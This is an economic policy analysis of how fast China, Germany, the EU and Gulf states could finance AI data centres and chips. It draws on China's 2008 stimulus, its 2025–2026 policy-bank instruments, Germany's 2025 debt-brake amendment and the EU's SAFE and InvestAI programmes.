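Most of China's AI investment comes from companies. Rhodium Group surveyed 13 of them in September 2026, including Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and the three state telecom operators. It expected Chinese AI capital expenditure to double in 2026 to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion), about 15% to 20% of the American level, and to grow another 39% in 2027, to roughly 1.3 trillion yuan. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, contributed most to the 2026 increase, although it is not one of the 13 companies listed.

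On these figures, Chinese companies will invest more in 2026 and 2027 combined than the reported state plan would spend in five years. If the state spent an additional 400 billion yuan a year, Chinese AI investment would rise by about 43% from its 2026 level. The increase would be smaller if state data centres took customers or chips from private ones.

The telecom operators would also have to increase their investment very fast. Wang reports that the three together invested nearly 40 billion yuan in computing in the first half of 2026. To carry out a programme of 400 billion yuan a year, they would need to invest at about five times that rate.

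Rhodium found that companies were short of both chips and cash. Tencent's investment fell during 2025 because it had trouble buying AI chips, while Alibaba, which designs its own and has more data centres abroad, was less affected. By 2026 Chinese factories were producing more chips, and Nvidia's H200, an older model that the US government had agreed to let Chinese companies buy, began arriving in August. Cash then became the more serious problem. The combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu fell from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. Tencent alone paid about 51 billion yuan in advance for AI-related purchases in the second quarter.

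Chinese AI companies rely more on bank loans and share sales, and less on bonds, than American ones do, so a fall in the stock market would make it harder for them to keep investing. Public money could replace the lost funding. Bank of China, one of the big state banks, has promised at least 300 billion yuan of finance for the computing industry by 2030, working with insurers, investment funds and leasing companies, according to Economic Information Daily.

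### More money, but not many more chips

China cannot solve the chip shortage with money nearly as quickly. The US restricts sales to China of the best AI chips and the machines for making them. The reported plan would add another restriction by requiring at least 80% domestic technology.

If 65% of the money goes on servers and networking equipment, as at Google, and 80% of that equipment is Chinese, the plan would buy roughly 208 billion yuan ($31 billion) of Chinese hardware a year. A plan ten times as large would buy more than $300 billion a year. SMIC, the main Chinese manufacturer of advanced chips, had total revenue of about $9 billion from all its chips in 2025. That comparison overstates the gap, because a finished server sells for many times what the factory charges for making its chips. But SMIC would still have to expand several times over without the best foreign equipment, so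 an emergency budget would mostly raise prices for the first year or two.

China's AI computing capacity is growing fast from a low base. By June 2026 it had reached 2,185 EFLOPS, up 177% in a year, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026). One EFLOPS is a billion billion operations per second, so this is roughly equal to 2.2 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. In 2025, Berg and Ho projected that the United States would have the equivalent of 27 million H100s by the end of 2027.

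The government could drop the 80% rule in an emergency and buy whatever chips Nvidia was allowed to sell. But the most likely emergency is a confrontation with the United States, which would then probably stop the sales. This gives Beijing a good reason to buy domestic chips now, even if it gets less computing for its money.

### Idle data centres and the next downturn

China has already built data centres that few people used. In its August report on the six networks, Yicai said the national network was supposed to fix scattered facilities, duplicate construction and low utilisation. A manager at the network's main site in Zhengzhou told Xinhua that less than half of the connected capacity was in use before his company began sharing work among data centres. He said it was now fully used, but his employer helps run the site and has an interest in saying so.

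In July 2025 President Xi Jinping asked officials whether every province really had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. Local leaders had rushed to build data centres because these counted towards their investment targets whether or not anyone rented them. Many had little experience of what AI developers needed, and bought chips that were badly suited to training large models or put their data centres too far from customers.

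The six networks could encourage the same behaviour. According to Wang, total investment in China fell by 7.2% in the first nine months of 2026, and officials want the networks to help reverse that. An official who needs to report more investment by December has a reason to start a data centre even if demand for it is uncertain. However, demand was much stronger in 2026 than in 2025. In one county near Beijing, where private companies provide over 80% of the planned investment, a data-centre manager told China Central Television that customers were pressing for early delivery.

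Christopher Cytera argues in *The AI Financial Fault Line* (Center for European Policy Analysis, 2026) that China's tolerance of waste could be an advantage. If demand for AI disappointed, he writes, American investors might cut back sharply, while the Chinese state could refinance weak projects, steer orders to domestic suppliers and keep important companies alive. China would waste more money, but its engineers and manufacturers would keep learning while their competitors paused. He acknowledges the drawbacks, including duplicate projects, indebted local governments and banks that extend bad loans when they should force companies to restructure.

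His argument is convincing for chip manufacturing, where companies get better by producing more and the state has supported them through years of losses. It is weaker for AI as a whole, because most of the investment comes from companies that depend on share sales and consumer spending, and their money could disappear in a downturn in China too. Even infrastructure investment, which the government largely directs, fell by 4.2% in the first nine months of 2026, despite the Politburo's support for the six networks.

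Keeping a struggling data centre open also preserves less value than keeping a railway or chip factory open. A half-empty railway may fill up as a city grows, but AI chips lose much of their value within a few years. If a state bank extends an idle data centre's loan until demand recovers, the borrower may have to replace most of the equipment before it can compete, while still owing money for the old chips.

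## China's 2008 stimulus and its use of state banks

China can increase investment much faster than its budget grows, because the state controls the largest banks and can press them to lend. In November 2008 the government announced a stimulus of 4 trillion yuan ($586 billion), of which the central government promised to pay only 1.18 trillion. The state pressed banks to lend that winter, and they increased their loans by 4.6 trillion yuan in the first three months of 2009, more than the programme's planned cost over 27 months. In 2025 and 2026 the government used a smaller and more controlled version of the same method, partly for AI.

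### From Lehman Brothers to the first projects

The American investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008. China's leaders had spent the summer worrying about inflation, but in October they learned that growth had slowed to 9%, the lowest rate in five years, according to Naughton, in *The Scramble to Maintain Growth*. The government then moved very quickly:

| Date | Step | Days since 15 September |
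|---|---|---|
| 5 November 2008 | The State Council decides on the 4 trillion yuan programme | 51 |
| 12 November | It approves projects worth more than 200 billion yuan | 58 |
| 5 December | The planning agency reports that 28 billion yuan of transport projects have begun | 81 |
| 18 December | It has allocated the first 100 billion yuan of central money | 94 |
| 31 March 2009 | Banks have lent 4.6 trillion yuan since 1 January | 197 |

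The time to authority was therefore 51 days and the time to contract about 81. Counting from October's growth figures would cut about five weeks from each. The time to contract is approximate because officials reported when work started, not when contracts were signed, and builders may have been preparing some of the projects for years. For example, one project approved on 12 November was a 93 billion yuan section of a gas pipeline that crosses 11 provinces (CCR's *Four Measures Implemented to Boost Domestic Demand* (2008)), which would have taken more than a week to plan.

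The Communist Party started the stimulus without waiting for the national legislature, which did not vote on the next budget until March 2009. In November 2008, the Party sent officials a secret order, Central Document No. 18, telling them to raise investment at once. Naughton's *Understanding the Chinese Stimulus Package* reports that the planning agency held an emergency meeting on 10 November, and that by the next evening a rural county in Shaanxi had set up a committee to carry out the order. The committee's head called the stimulus "an extremely rare and precious opportunity" to get local projects funded. Within a month, 18 provinces had proposed projects worth 25 trillion yuan, over 80% of China's yearly output.

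The programme was equal to 12.5% of 2008 GDP, or about 5.5% a year. A quarter of it was for rebuilding after that year's Sichuan earthquake, and the government had already committed much of that money. The central government's share was 3.7% of GDP. Local governments and businesses had to provide the other 2.8 trillion yuan, but a 1994 law banned local governments from borrowing.

### How cities got around the borrowing ban

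Cities got around the ban by setting up *local government financing vehicles*, companies they owned that could legally borrow. A few had existed for years under tight restrictions. In March 2009 the bank regulator openly encouraged local governments to use them.

Suppose a city wants to build a ring road for 1 billion yuan. China requires a project's owner to provide part of the cost as *project capital*, which ranks behind the bank loans and absorbs losses first. If the minimum is 25%, the city needs 250 million yuan of capital, but it has only 50 million, from the central government. It sets up a financing vehicle and gives it some land. A state bank lends the vehicle the other 200 million on a very long term, and the government now allows this loan to count as capital. A commercial bank lends the remaining 750 million, secured on the land. The central government has contributed only 50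 million yuan, and the city's own budget shows no new debt. The city expects to repay the banks by selling land near the road, so a fall in land prices would reduce both the value of the security and the money available for repayment.

The central bank made sure the banks had money to lend. It lowered interest rates and lifted its limits on lending, according to a US diplomatic cable published by Scoop. It also cut the share of deposits that large banks had to keep in reserve from 17.5% to 16%. Banks would not normally have wanted to finance roads and sewers that earn little revenue. But the Party appoints the heads of the big state banks, and Naughton thought loan officers could infer that nobody would blame them for bad loans to approved projects.

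In December 2008, China's leadership set a target of 4 trillion yuan of new loans for all of 2009. Banks passed it before the end of March. New loans in that quarter came to 15.3% of annual GDP, about three times the usual level. They were 35 times the 130 billion yuan that the central government distributed for investment in the same months. New loans for the full year reached about 9.6 trillion yuan, roughly double the 2008 figure. Lending through state banks was very fast, but the government had little control over the total.

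### Who got the credit

*The Long Shadow of China's Fiscal Expansion* (Bai, Hsieh and Song, 2016) is the most thorough study of what happened next. Bai, Hsieh and Song first looked for where the spending had taken place, since the official deficit rose by only 0.6% of GDP. Published budgets showed about 1 trillion yuan more spending in 2009 and 2010 than if the relevant categories had kept their usual share of GDP. National audits of the financing vehicles showed 3.6 trillion yuan of extra borrowing, calculated in the same way. The total of about 4.6 trillion exceeded the government's target of 4 trillion, and more than three-quarters of it was outside the budget.

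The borrowing continued after the stimulus ended. The three economists estimated that the vehicles owed about 45 trillion yuan, or roughly 65% of GDP, by the end of 2015. This is their least certain figure, because only vehicles that sell bonds publish accounts, and the economists had to extrapolate to thousands of smaller ones. Official figures, which leave out debt for commercial ventures, implied 23 trillion. In 2014 and 2015 the vehicles spent about 11% of GDP a year, mostly on businesses such as property development and car manufacturing. The central government tried to restrict them with new rules in 2010, 2012 and 2014, but in May 2015, as growth slowed, it told banks to keep lending to them.

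Bai and his co-authors argued that local officials used this money to help favoured companies. The researchers had no list of these companies, so they used publicly traded firms as a stand-in. Those firms' debt rose from 67% of their yearly revenue in 2008 to 82% in 2009, and reached 100% by 2015. Among industrial firms in general, it rose only from 50% to 53% in 2009.

To see whether the credit was going to the wrong places, the economists compared how much private industrial firms produced per yuan of capital. If one factory produces 30 yuan a year for every 100 yuan of capital and its competitor produces 10, the country would gain by moving capital to the first. The gaps between firms narrowed slightly between 1998 and 2007 but were much wider by 2013. The economists concluded that misallocated capital had probably slowed productivity growth, perhaps permanently, though they did not estimate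 by how much.

The data on gaps between firms are missing for 2008 to 2010, when the stimulus happened. *Credit Allocation Under Economic Stimulus* (Cong, Gao and colleagues, 2019) supplies much of what is missing, using confidential loan records from the 19 largest banks matched to manufacturers' accounts. The new credit went disproportionately to state-owned firms and to firms that produced less with their capital, reversing the trend before 2008. *Policy Distortion in Credit Allocation* (Ho, Li and colleagues) found that one large state bank also cut its interest rates more for state firms than for comparable private ones. These loan records are stronger evidence than the comparison of listed firms because they show directly which firms the banks lent to.

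Many of the loans also outlasted the plan. *The Financing of Local Government in China* (Chen, He and Liu) showed that provinces with unusually fast loan growth in 2009 sold more bonds through their financing vehicles between 2012 and 2015. They needed the money to repay the old loans, and some of it came from lightly regulated savings products sold to households.

### The case for the stimulus

In early 2009 Chinese officials estimated that about 20 million migrant workers had lost their jobs. Growth had fallen to about 6% and exports were collapsing. By mid-2009 growth was back to its pre-crisis level, while the United States and Europe were still in deep trouble. VoxChina's *The Dark Side of the Chinese Fiscal Stimulus* accepts that China escaped the Great Recession, although it is mainly about how the stimulus hurt private firms. Critics at the time wanted tax cuts or more spending on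 pensions and health. Those might have been fairer, but it would have been hard for them to offset such a steep downturn because household consumption was only 35% of GDP.

China also got a lot of infrastructure. Much of the money went into railways, roads and city transport, and the World Bank later estimated that the high-speed rail network had an economic return of about 8% a year. That return includes travellers' time savings and other benefits that don't appear in the railway's accounts, so a project can benefit the country even if its owner can't repay its bank loans.

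Two economists who commented on the paper by Bai, Hsieh and Song doubted its larger claim. Maurice Obstfeld, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, thought China's slowdown was too sharp for local borrowing to be the main cause. Linda Tesar of the University of Michigan pointed out that an inefficient investment still adds to output unless it takes money from a better one. Her objection is a good one for 2009, when many of the workers and steel mills would otherwise have been idle, but weaker for 2014, when the economy was growing at about 7% and local financing vehicles were still borrowing heavily. Hsieh replied that he was worried about the borrowing system left behind by the 2009–10 spending, and that the paper was not about how efficient that spending was.

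The 2009 lending is easier to defend than similar lending for an emergency AI programme would be, because a stimulus partly succeeds if it puts idle people to work on almost anything. An AI programme fails if the money goes to data centres that cannot train or run good models. The loan records suggest that banks favour state firms when they lend in a hurry, so fast credit for AI would probably go to the state telecom operators ahead of private companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance, which have more experience building large models.

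### The 500 billion yuan instrument of 2025

On 29 September 2025 the planning agency announced a "new policy-based financial instrument" of 500 billion yuan, a little under 0.4% of GDP. It works through China's three policy banks, state-owned banks that lend for government objectives. Each set up a fund that invests in projects by buying shares or making loans that rank behind other debts (Du 2026, *China Starts Deploying USD119.3 Billion Through New Financing Tool*). The central bank can supply the policy banks with long-term funding for this at low interest rates. The instrument therefore provides project capital, the part of the cost that cities struggled to raise in 2009.

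For example, a company planning a 1 billion yuan data centre might need 200 million yuan of capital but have only 100 million. If a policy bank's fund adds the other 100 million, commercial banks can lend the remaining 800 million. The policy banks said their 500 billion yuan would support projects costing 7.08 trillion yuan in total, about 14 times as much.

The China Development Bank, the largest of the three, placed its 250 billion yuan in 1,054 projects by 28 October (GMT8 Press, *The China Development Bank has completed the issuance of 250 billion yuan*, 2025). All three banks had finished by 30 October, 31 days after the announcement. But local officials had been drawing up project lists since May, according to ChainCatcher's *500 billion yuan of new policy-based financial instruments* (2025), so the whole process took at least five months. The banks count money as placed when it reaches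 a project, which may be well before builders spend it.

No published figure gives AI's share of the total, but it was probably well below 40%. The Export-Import Bank put more than 40% of its 100 billion yuan into digital and AI projects, according to China Daily's *New financial tool spurs tech projects*. The China Development Bank put 98 billion yuan, or 39%, into a category that included consumption as well as digital and AI projects (环球网's *5000亿元“准财政”资金到位,预计撬动超7万亿投资*). The Agricultural Development Bank counted its entire 150 billion yuan under the same headings, which suggests that they were very broad.

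The government did this again in 2026 with 800 billion yuan. The policy banks first invested on 1 September, in a hydroelectric storage plant, and finished investing eight weeks later, on 28 October. Xinhua's *China issues 800 bln yuan via financial instruments to expand investment* (2026) reports that nearly half of the Export-Import Bank's 120 billion yuan went to emerging sectors such as AI and the digital economy. The projects' total cost was about 11.6 trillion yuan.

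These totals greatly overstate the effect on the economy, because they cover several years of spending and many projects that would have gone ahead anyway. Investment in China was already falling when the first round began and kept falling in 2026. If the 2025 round had added 7 trillion yuan of construction, total investment would almost certainly have grown.

### Could the same method pay for AI?

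The borrowing system of 2009 has largely gone. The number of financing vehicles fell by 92% between March 2023 and September 2026, and local governments' hidden debt fell from 14.3 trillion yuan at the end of 2023 to 6.5 trillion two years later, according to Cheng (2026), in *China's LGFVs Face Test of Survival After Debt Cleanup*. Provinces replaced much of that debt by selling official bonds, and their official debt reached 60.65 trillion yuan in September 2026 (Chen (2026), in *China's Pace of Shutting Down Local Gov't Financing Vehicles Speeds Up*), about 41% of GDP. In the same month, the Party's discipline commission and the finance ministry publicised six cases in which they had held officials to account for hidden borrowing. These cases will make mayors slow to borrow secretly for a data centre, even if Beijing says it is urgent. However, the reversal of May 2015 shows that the leadership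 can change policy quickly when growth is at stake.

Cities also have less to borrow against. Land sales brought in 978 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, 31.5% less than a year earlier, Xi Chunying wrote on the Chinese business site Huxiu in October 2026. They had brought in 8.7 trillion yuan in all of 2021. Cities can no longer count on rising land prices to repay infrastructure loans, and a data centre raises nearby land values much less than a road or metro line does.

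The banks are also weaker than they were in 2008. At the end of that year fewer than 3% of their loans were in default, after a costly clean-up of the bad debts of the 1990s, and they earned comfortable margins. In 2025 the gap between what they earned on loans and what they paid for funds was only about 1.4 percentage points. One reason is that official bonds have replaced hidden debt, which Xi Chunying wrote cut the average interest rate on that debt by more than 2.5 points. If bonds replaced all of the 7.8 trillion yuan by which hidden debt fell, borrowers are saving about 195 billion yuan a year and their lenders are losing the same amount. Banks hold about 68% of local government bonds and foreigners almost none, so China is unlikely to face the kind of sell-off that Britain did in 2022. But cheap lending reduces bank profits and eventually costs the government money. In 2025 the finance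 ministry had to put 500 billion yuan of new capital into four big state banks.

None of this would prevent a push for AI on the scale under discussion, because the sums are small compared with 2009. In the first quarter of that year, banks lent about 10% of GDP more than usual. Extra lending of 1% of GDP today would be nearly 1.5 trillion yuan, more than three times the 400 billion a year in the reported plan for a national computing network. If capital had to cover 20% of the network's cost, the policy banks would need to provide 80 billion yuan a year, a tenth of what they placed in 2026. Commercial banks could lend the rest without much strain, at least for a few years, though chips would still be scarce.

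The harder problem is dividing the money. In 2008 the planning agency gave each province a rough idea of its share, based partly on population. This suited clinics and village roads, which every county needs. The 2025 round supported more than 2,300 projects, averaging about 217 million yuan each. In 2026 the Agricultural Development Bank spread nearly 200 billion yuan over almost 2,000 projects in AI, green energy and other fields, or about 100 million each. The largest AI developers now want one-gigawatt sites. At the Hebei data-centre company's price of 500 million yuan for a 50-megawatt building, a site that size would cost 10 billion yuan, excluding chips. Small data centres can serve nearby customers but are much less useful for training a very large model, which needs many chips with very fast connections between them.

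Local officials would push for a share of any AI money, as they did with the 2008 stimulus, and spreading it widely would satisfy more of them. Beijing could instead have the policy banks finance a few large sites directly, through the state telecom operators or private AI companies. China has built national projects this way, including the gas pipeline that the State Council approved a week after deciding on the stimulus. If sites and power connections were already prepared, a direct programme could probably place its first money within a month or two. Otherwise, the planning agency would first have to choose among provinces that all wanted a site.

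## Germany's 2025 constitutional change and the European Union's joint borrowing

Germany and the European Union have some of the strictest limits on public borrowing in the world. Germany's limit is in its constitution, and the EU's depends on treaties between 27 countries. Yet in spring 2025 both gained the power to borrow very large sums for defence and infrastructure within three months of deciding to. In February 2025 the EU also announced a plan for very large AI data centres. This plan required no change to any borrowing limit, but by early December 2026 the EU had not awarded any contracts.

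### The debt brake

Germany adopted its debt brake (*Schuldenbremse*) in 2009. It limits the federal government's deficit, adjusted for the state of the economy, to 0.35% of GDP, or about €15 billion a year. A majority of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, can suspend the limit in a natural disaster or another emergency outside the government's control, as it did during the pandemic.

In November 2023 the Constitutional Court made the emergency exception to Germany's debt brake much harder to use. The government had moved €60 billion of unused pandemic borrowing authority to its climate fund, and the court cancelled the move, partly because the new spending had too little to do with the pandemic. The exception would therefore be a risky way to fund AI. A cyberattack that shut down hospitals would probably count as an emergency, but a rival country developing a better AI model probably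 would not.

The safer way around the limit is to amend the constitution. This takes two-thirds of the Bundestag and two-thirds of the Bundesrat, where the 16 state governments vote. Germany amended it in 2022 to create a €100 billion fund for its armed forces, and the Bundestag approved the change 99 days after Russia invaded Ukraine.

### The last month of the old Bundestag

Germans elected a new Bundestag on 23 February 2025. Five days later President Trump quarrelled with Ukraine's president on camera, and on 3 March the United States suspended military aid to Ukraine. On 4 March the conservative CDU/CSU and the Social Democrats (SPD), who were discussing a coalition, agreed on a plan to exempt most defence spending from the debt brake, create a €500 billion infrastructure fund and let the states borrow a little (Bundestag, 2025).

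The parties could not leave the constitutional change to the new Bundestag, because the far-right AfD and the Left party had together won more than a third of its seats. The CDU/CSU, the SPD and the Greens would have 413 of the 630 seats, seven short of two-thirds. In the outgoing Bundestag they had 520 of 733, 31 more than they needed. The old Bundestag keeps its powers until the new one meets, at most 30 days after the election, so the parties had until 25 March.

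Members of four other parties asked the Constitutional Court to stop the special session, according to Oppenhoff's *Bundestag adopts historic fiscal package* (2025), but the court let it go ahead. In the first debate, on 13 March, an opponent said that an outgoing Bundestag should meet only for business that could not wait, and that every party had respected this for 75 years (Bundestag record). The procedure was legal, but critics had reason to be angry, because the CDU/CSU had campaigned on keeping the debt brake and voters had just elected a parliament that might well have rejected the change.

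The Greens held the deciding votes (Noerr, *German Bundestag approves exemption from the debt brake for defence spending*, 2025) and at first refused to support the change. On 14 March they agreed in return for €100 billion for the climate fund and a requirement that the new investment be additional to existing plans. The final Bundestag text also widened the defence exemption to include civil protection, the intelligence services, computer security and aid to countries under illegal attack. Combined spending on defence and these areas above 1% of GDP (about €43 billion) no longer counts towards the debt limit.

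512 members voted for the package on 18 March, 23 more than it needed. The Bundesrat approved it on 21 March and the president signed it the next day, 18 days after the parties' agreement.

### How lenders reacted

Germany's ten-year yield rose from about 2.5% to 2.8% on 5 March, its largest daily rise in decades, and reached about 2.9% the following week. Niederlausitz aktuell, a regional news site, put the possible new debt at up to €1 trillion, or 23% of GDP. Under CBO's rule for US debt, that much borrowing would raise yields by 46 basis points, close to the actual rise of about 40. British yields rose far more in 2022 than the rule would imply.

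The euro also gained more than 4% against the dollar that week, unlike the pound in 2022. Investors seem to have sold German bonds because they expected more borrowing and faster growth, not because they doubted that Germany would repay. Germany's relatively low debt, a little over 60% of GDP, helped. By the end of April the yield had fallen back to around 2.5%, mostly because Trump's tariffs had made investors look for safe assets. It ended the year near 2.9%.

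### Where the €500 billion has gone

The constitutional amendment allowed the government to borrow, but the government still needed an ordinary law to set up the fund and a budget to spend from it. The Bundestag passed both on 18 September 2025, 198 days after the parties' agreement. The previous coalition had collapsed before passing a 2025 budget, so the new government had to prepare a new one.

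By the end of July 2026 the government had used 10% of the fund, according to the news agency dpa-AFX's *Zehn Prozent des Sondertopfs für Infrastruktur aufgebraucht* (2026). n-tv's *SPD-Präsidium bejubelt erste Erfolge des Sondervermögens* (2026) describes this spending, roughly €50 billion, as in line with the plan. That is fair, since spending the fund evenly over its planned 12 years would come to €42 billion a year. But an expert panel at the finance ministry criticised the pace and the choice of priorities (MOZ's *500 Milliarden Euro Sondervermögen*). Railways and bridges need designs, permits and builders, and much of the money has to pass through states and towns that are short of planners.

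The 2022 armed forces fund is a better guide to how fast Germany could buy chips, because the government used it to order equipment from a small number of companies. The government had committed about 82% of the €100 billion by the end of 2024, 31 months after the vote, according to the Bundestag bill of March 2025.

There is dispute over how much of the infrastructure money pays for additional investment. Suppose the transport ministry spends €20 billion a year on railways from the ordinary budget. The government moves €8 billion of that spending to the new fund and uses the freed money for pensions. The fund's accounts show €8 billion of railway investment, but the country gets no additional track. To prevent this, the law requires the ordinary budget to spend at least 10% on investment, but that threshold is low enough to still allow many such shifts.

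The ifo Institute, a Munich economic research institute, concluded that federal investment in 2025 had risen by only a small fraction of what the fund borrowed. In July 2026 it accused the government of accounting tricks after a decision to move some of the infrastructure money to defence (Money.pl, *Niemcy pompują budżet. Ifo krytykuje sztuczki księgowe*, 2026). The think tank Zukunft KlimaSozial made a similar complaint about the climate fund, saying it was growing to almost €40 billion while shifting from investment towards cheaper energy for companies (Wehrmann, *Germany's 2027 budget plans fall short on climate fairness, future-oriented investments*, 2026).

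The law lists digitalisation and research among the purposes of the €500 billion fund, so the government could use it for computing. However, AI does not have its own share, and much of the digital money in the first plans was for broadband.

### Borrowing by 27 countries at once

The EU's yearly budget is about 1% of its members' income, and the treaties require it to balance. When the EU borrows, lenders rely on its right to collect more money from its members later, up to a ceiling. All 27 governments must agree to raise that ceiling, and each country must then ratify the decision, usually by a vote in parliament.

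More than half of the pandemic recovery fund was grants, which the countries receiving them don't have to repay, so all EU members had to promise larger future contributions to cover the borrowing. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a €750 billion fund on 27 May 2020, equal to about 5% of the EU's GDP. National leaders agreed that July on €390 billion of grants and €360 billion of loans. Hungary and Poland held up the decision in November over a rule that tied EU money to respect for the rule of law. In spring 2021, Germany's Constitutional Court paused ratification for almost four weeks. The last countries ratified at the end of May, and the first payments went out on 3 August 2021. Italy received about €25 billion ten days later.

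The announcement helped Italy long before the money arrived, because lower yields made it cheaper for the country to borrow for itself. Italy's ten-year yield fell from about 1.9% in mid-May 2020 to 1.0% at the end of July, although the European Central Bank's bond purchases account for some of that fall.

In 2025, the Commission chose a way to fund defence that no single country could block. It proposed €150 billion of loans, called Security Action for Europe (SAFE), under Article 122 of the EU treaty. This article allows emergency economic measures, for example during severe shortages of certain products. It requires only a qualified majority in the Council, where national governments vote, which means at least 15 of the 27 countries with at least 65% of the EU's population. The European Parliament has no vote, and in August 2025 it sued over the use of the article. Because each borrowing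 country must repay its own loan, the existing ceiling on contributions was high enough to reassure lenders, and no national parliament had to ratify anything. Twenty-six governments voted for SAFE and Hungary abstained.

| | Pandemic recovery fund | SAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Support | €390 billion of grants, €360 billion of loans | €150 billion of loans |
| Agreement needed | All 27 governments, then ratification in each country | Qualified majority of governments |
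| Formal proposal | 27 May 2020 | 19 March 2025 |
| Power to borrow | 1 June 2021 (day 370) | 29 May 2025 (day 71) |
| Council approves the first national spending plans | 13 July 2021 (day 412) | 11 February 2026 (day 329) |

SAFE gained its legal authority 299 days faster than the recovery fund, but its lead had shrunk to 83 days by the time the Council approved the first spending plans. Governments had written their recovery plans while they waited for ratification, whereas they started their SAFE plans later and had until the end of November 2025 to submit them.

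SAFE can pay for military AI, but probably not for a large order of Nvidia chips, because at least 65% of the cost of a product's components must generally come from the EU, Ukraine or a few closely associated countries.

### InvestAI and its €200 billion

On 11 February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, announced InvestAI, which would "mobilise" €200 billion for AI in Europe. Most of this would not be public money. In her speech, quoted in *From Frameworks to Factories* (Warso and Keseru, 2026), she attributed €150 billion to pledges from the European AI Champions Initiative, a group of companies and investors, and said that the EU could "top up" by €50 billion. EU officials declined repeated requests from the magazine *Communications of the ACM* to discuss who would contribute.

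The public part was not all new either. The first money was to come from existing programmes for research, digital technology and investment guarantees, according to the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025). Open Future's *Private Investors are Steering Europe's AI Race* (2026) argues that the Commission often builds a headline figure from funds it has already committed. In April 2026, for example, the Commission advertised €1 billion for AI adoption, mainly from two programmes. Since 2018, it had expected those programmes to provide at least €1 billion a year for AI. Warso and Keseru found that outsiders can't easily check the larger totals because the EU has no consistent method for labelling AI spending.

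The most specific part of InvestAI was a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", data centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each. The Commission planned four at first and later up to seven. In 2025 EuroHPC, the joint body that buys supercomputers for the EU and its members, expected to invite formal bids in the fourth quarter of that year (EuroHPC JU slides), but it did so on 30 July 2026, 534 days after von der Leyen's speech. In the meantime the EU had to change EuroHPC's founding law, and the countries taking part had to sign a joint purchasing agreement. They also had to promise their share of the money before anyone could bid (EuroHPC JU guidance).

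By then the total was €30 billion. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026), an EU website, gives the maximum for each site, from which the public share can be worked out:

| | Four smaller sites | Three larger sites | EU total | With national matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase one | €100 million each | €200 million each | €1 billion | €2 billion |
| Phase two | €400 million each | €800 million each | €4 billion | €8 billion |

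Private investors are supposed to provide the other €20 billion. Only the EU's €1 billion for phase one is secure, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). That is 0.5% of the original €200 billion headline figure. Phase two depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028 and requires all 27 governments to agree. Even the full €30 billion, which DW (2026) converts to $34 billion, is about what American firms invest in data centres in 16 days.

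Bidders also have to raise most of the cash before they receive much public money. The EU and its members will mainly pay by buying computing time, and under the earlier guidance they were expected to spread those payments over five years. A guaranteed customer makes it easier to get a bank loan, but the consortium still has to borrow.

Three weeks before the first deadline, 12 November, EuroHPC had received no bids and moved the deadline to 3 December (Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026)). Bidders often wait until the last few days, so this may not mean that nobody was interested. Two weeks later EuroHPC gave the smaller projects until 4 February 2027 so that countries could finish their national budget procedures (EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026)). At the end of November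 it moved the deadline for the larger projects to 30 December. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026) reports that the Commission still expected to choose winners in early 2027. The sites would then have up to 18 months to open, so the first might be running in the second half of 2028, more than three years after the announcement.

Spain's case shows why national budgets are a problem. Spain and Portugal had committed €200 million for phase one, enough to match the EU's contribution to a larger site. For phase two, when the EU might offer that site €800 million, Spain had found €50 million (Economía Digital's *España y Portugal, sin acuerdo para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026)). Some countries had hoped to use their share of the pandemic recovery fund. But in March 2026 the KI Bundesverband (2026), a German AI industry association,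 warned that they would have to sign contracts by June and pay out the money by August. EuroHPC opened the bidding a month after the deadline for signing contracts.

### If Europe faced an AI emergency

Borrowing rules constrained Europe much less in 2025 than their wording suggests. Germany changed its constitution in 18 days and the EU created SAFE in 71 days, because large majorities already agreed on the threat from Russia and no longer trusted the United States to deal with it. A debt limit may therefore not be a fixed barrier, even when changing it takes two-thirds of a parliament. But that majority can easily be missing. The German parties would have been seven votes short if they had reached their agreement a month later.

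Germany's 2025 constitutional change lets the government borrow for military computing, or for chips for its intelligence services and cyber defence, through an ordinary budget vote instead of a two-thirds majority. A data centre for private companies would be harder to fit into this exemption from the borrowing limit. A €100 billion programme would cost 2.3% of Germany's GDP, about seven times the share that $100 billion would take in the United States, but lenders accepted a much larger package in 2025.

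The EU could probably authorise AI loans under Article 122 within about ten weeks, since a severe chip shortage is close to what the article describes. Loans would help only countries willing to take on more debt. Germany did not apply for SAFE loans because it can borrow cheaply by itself, and France and Italy already owe more than 110% of their GDP. Grants for a shared European project on the scale of the recovery fund would again need approval from all 27 governments, and Hungary and Poland held up that fund in 2020.

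European governments would then have to buy most of the chips from American companies. The Commission has signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to supply the gigafactories, but these are not delivery contracts. If the United States were running its own emergency programme, it could use priority orders to put its own purchases first.

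## Public investment funds in the Gulf, Japan and South Korea

Some governments can put money into AI without waiting for a yearly budget vote, because they own investment funds that already hold the money or can borrow it. In Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia, a few members of the ruling families can approve a deal worth billions of dollars. South Korea's parliament set up a five-year fund and left officials to choose the projects. Japan's parliament still votes on the money, but it passes extra budgets so routinely that chip companies can almost plan on them.

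### How a sovereign wealth fund works

A *sovereign wealth fund* is a pool of investments that a government owns. In the Gulf, most of the money comes from oil. The state oil company pays taxes and dividends to the government, which spends part of the income and puts some of the rest into the fund. The fund's managers can sell one investment to buy another without a new government budget.

A fund's size is a poor guide to how much it could spend in an emergency. A fund with $100 billion of assets might hold $5 billion in bank deposits, $20 billion in foreign shares and bonds, $35 billion in large stakes in companies on the home stock exchange, and $40 billion in airports, unlisted companies and half-built resorts. It could raise nearly $25 billion within weeks from the deposits and foreign securities. Selling the local shares would push their price down, and the resorts might have no buyer.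 The fund could borrow against these assets, but only as much as lenders thought it could repay.

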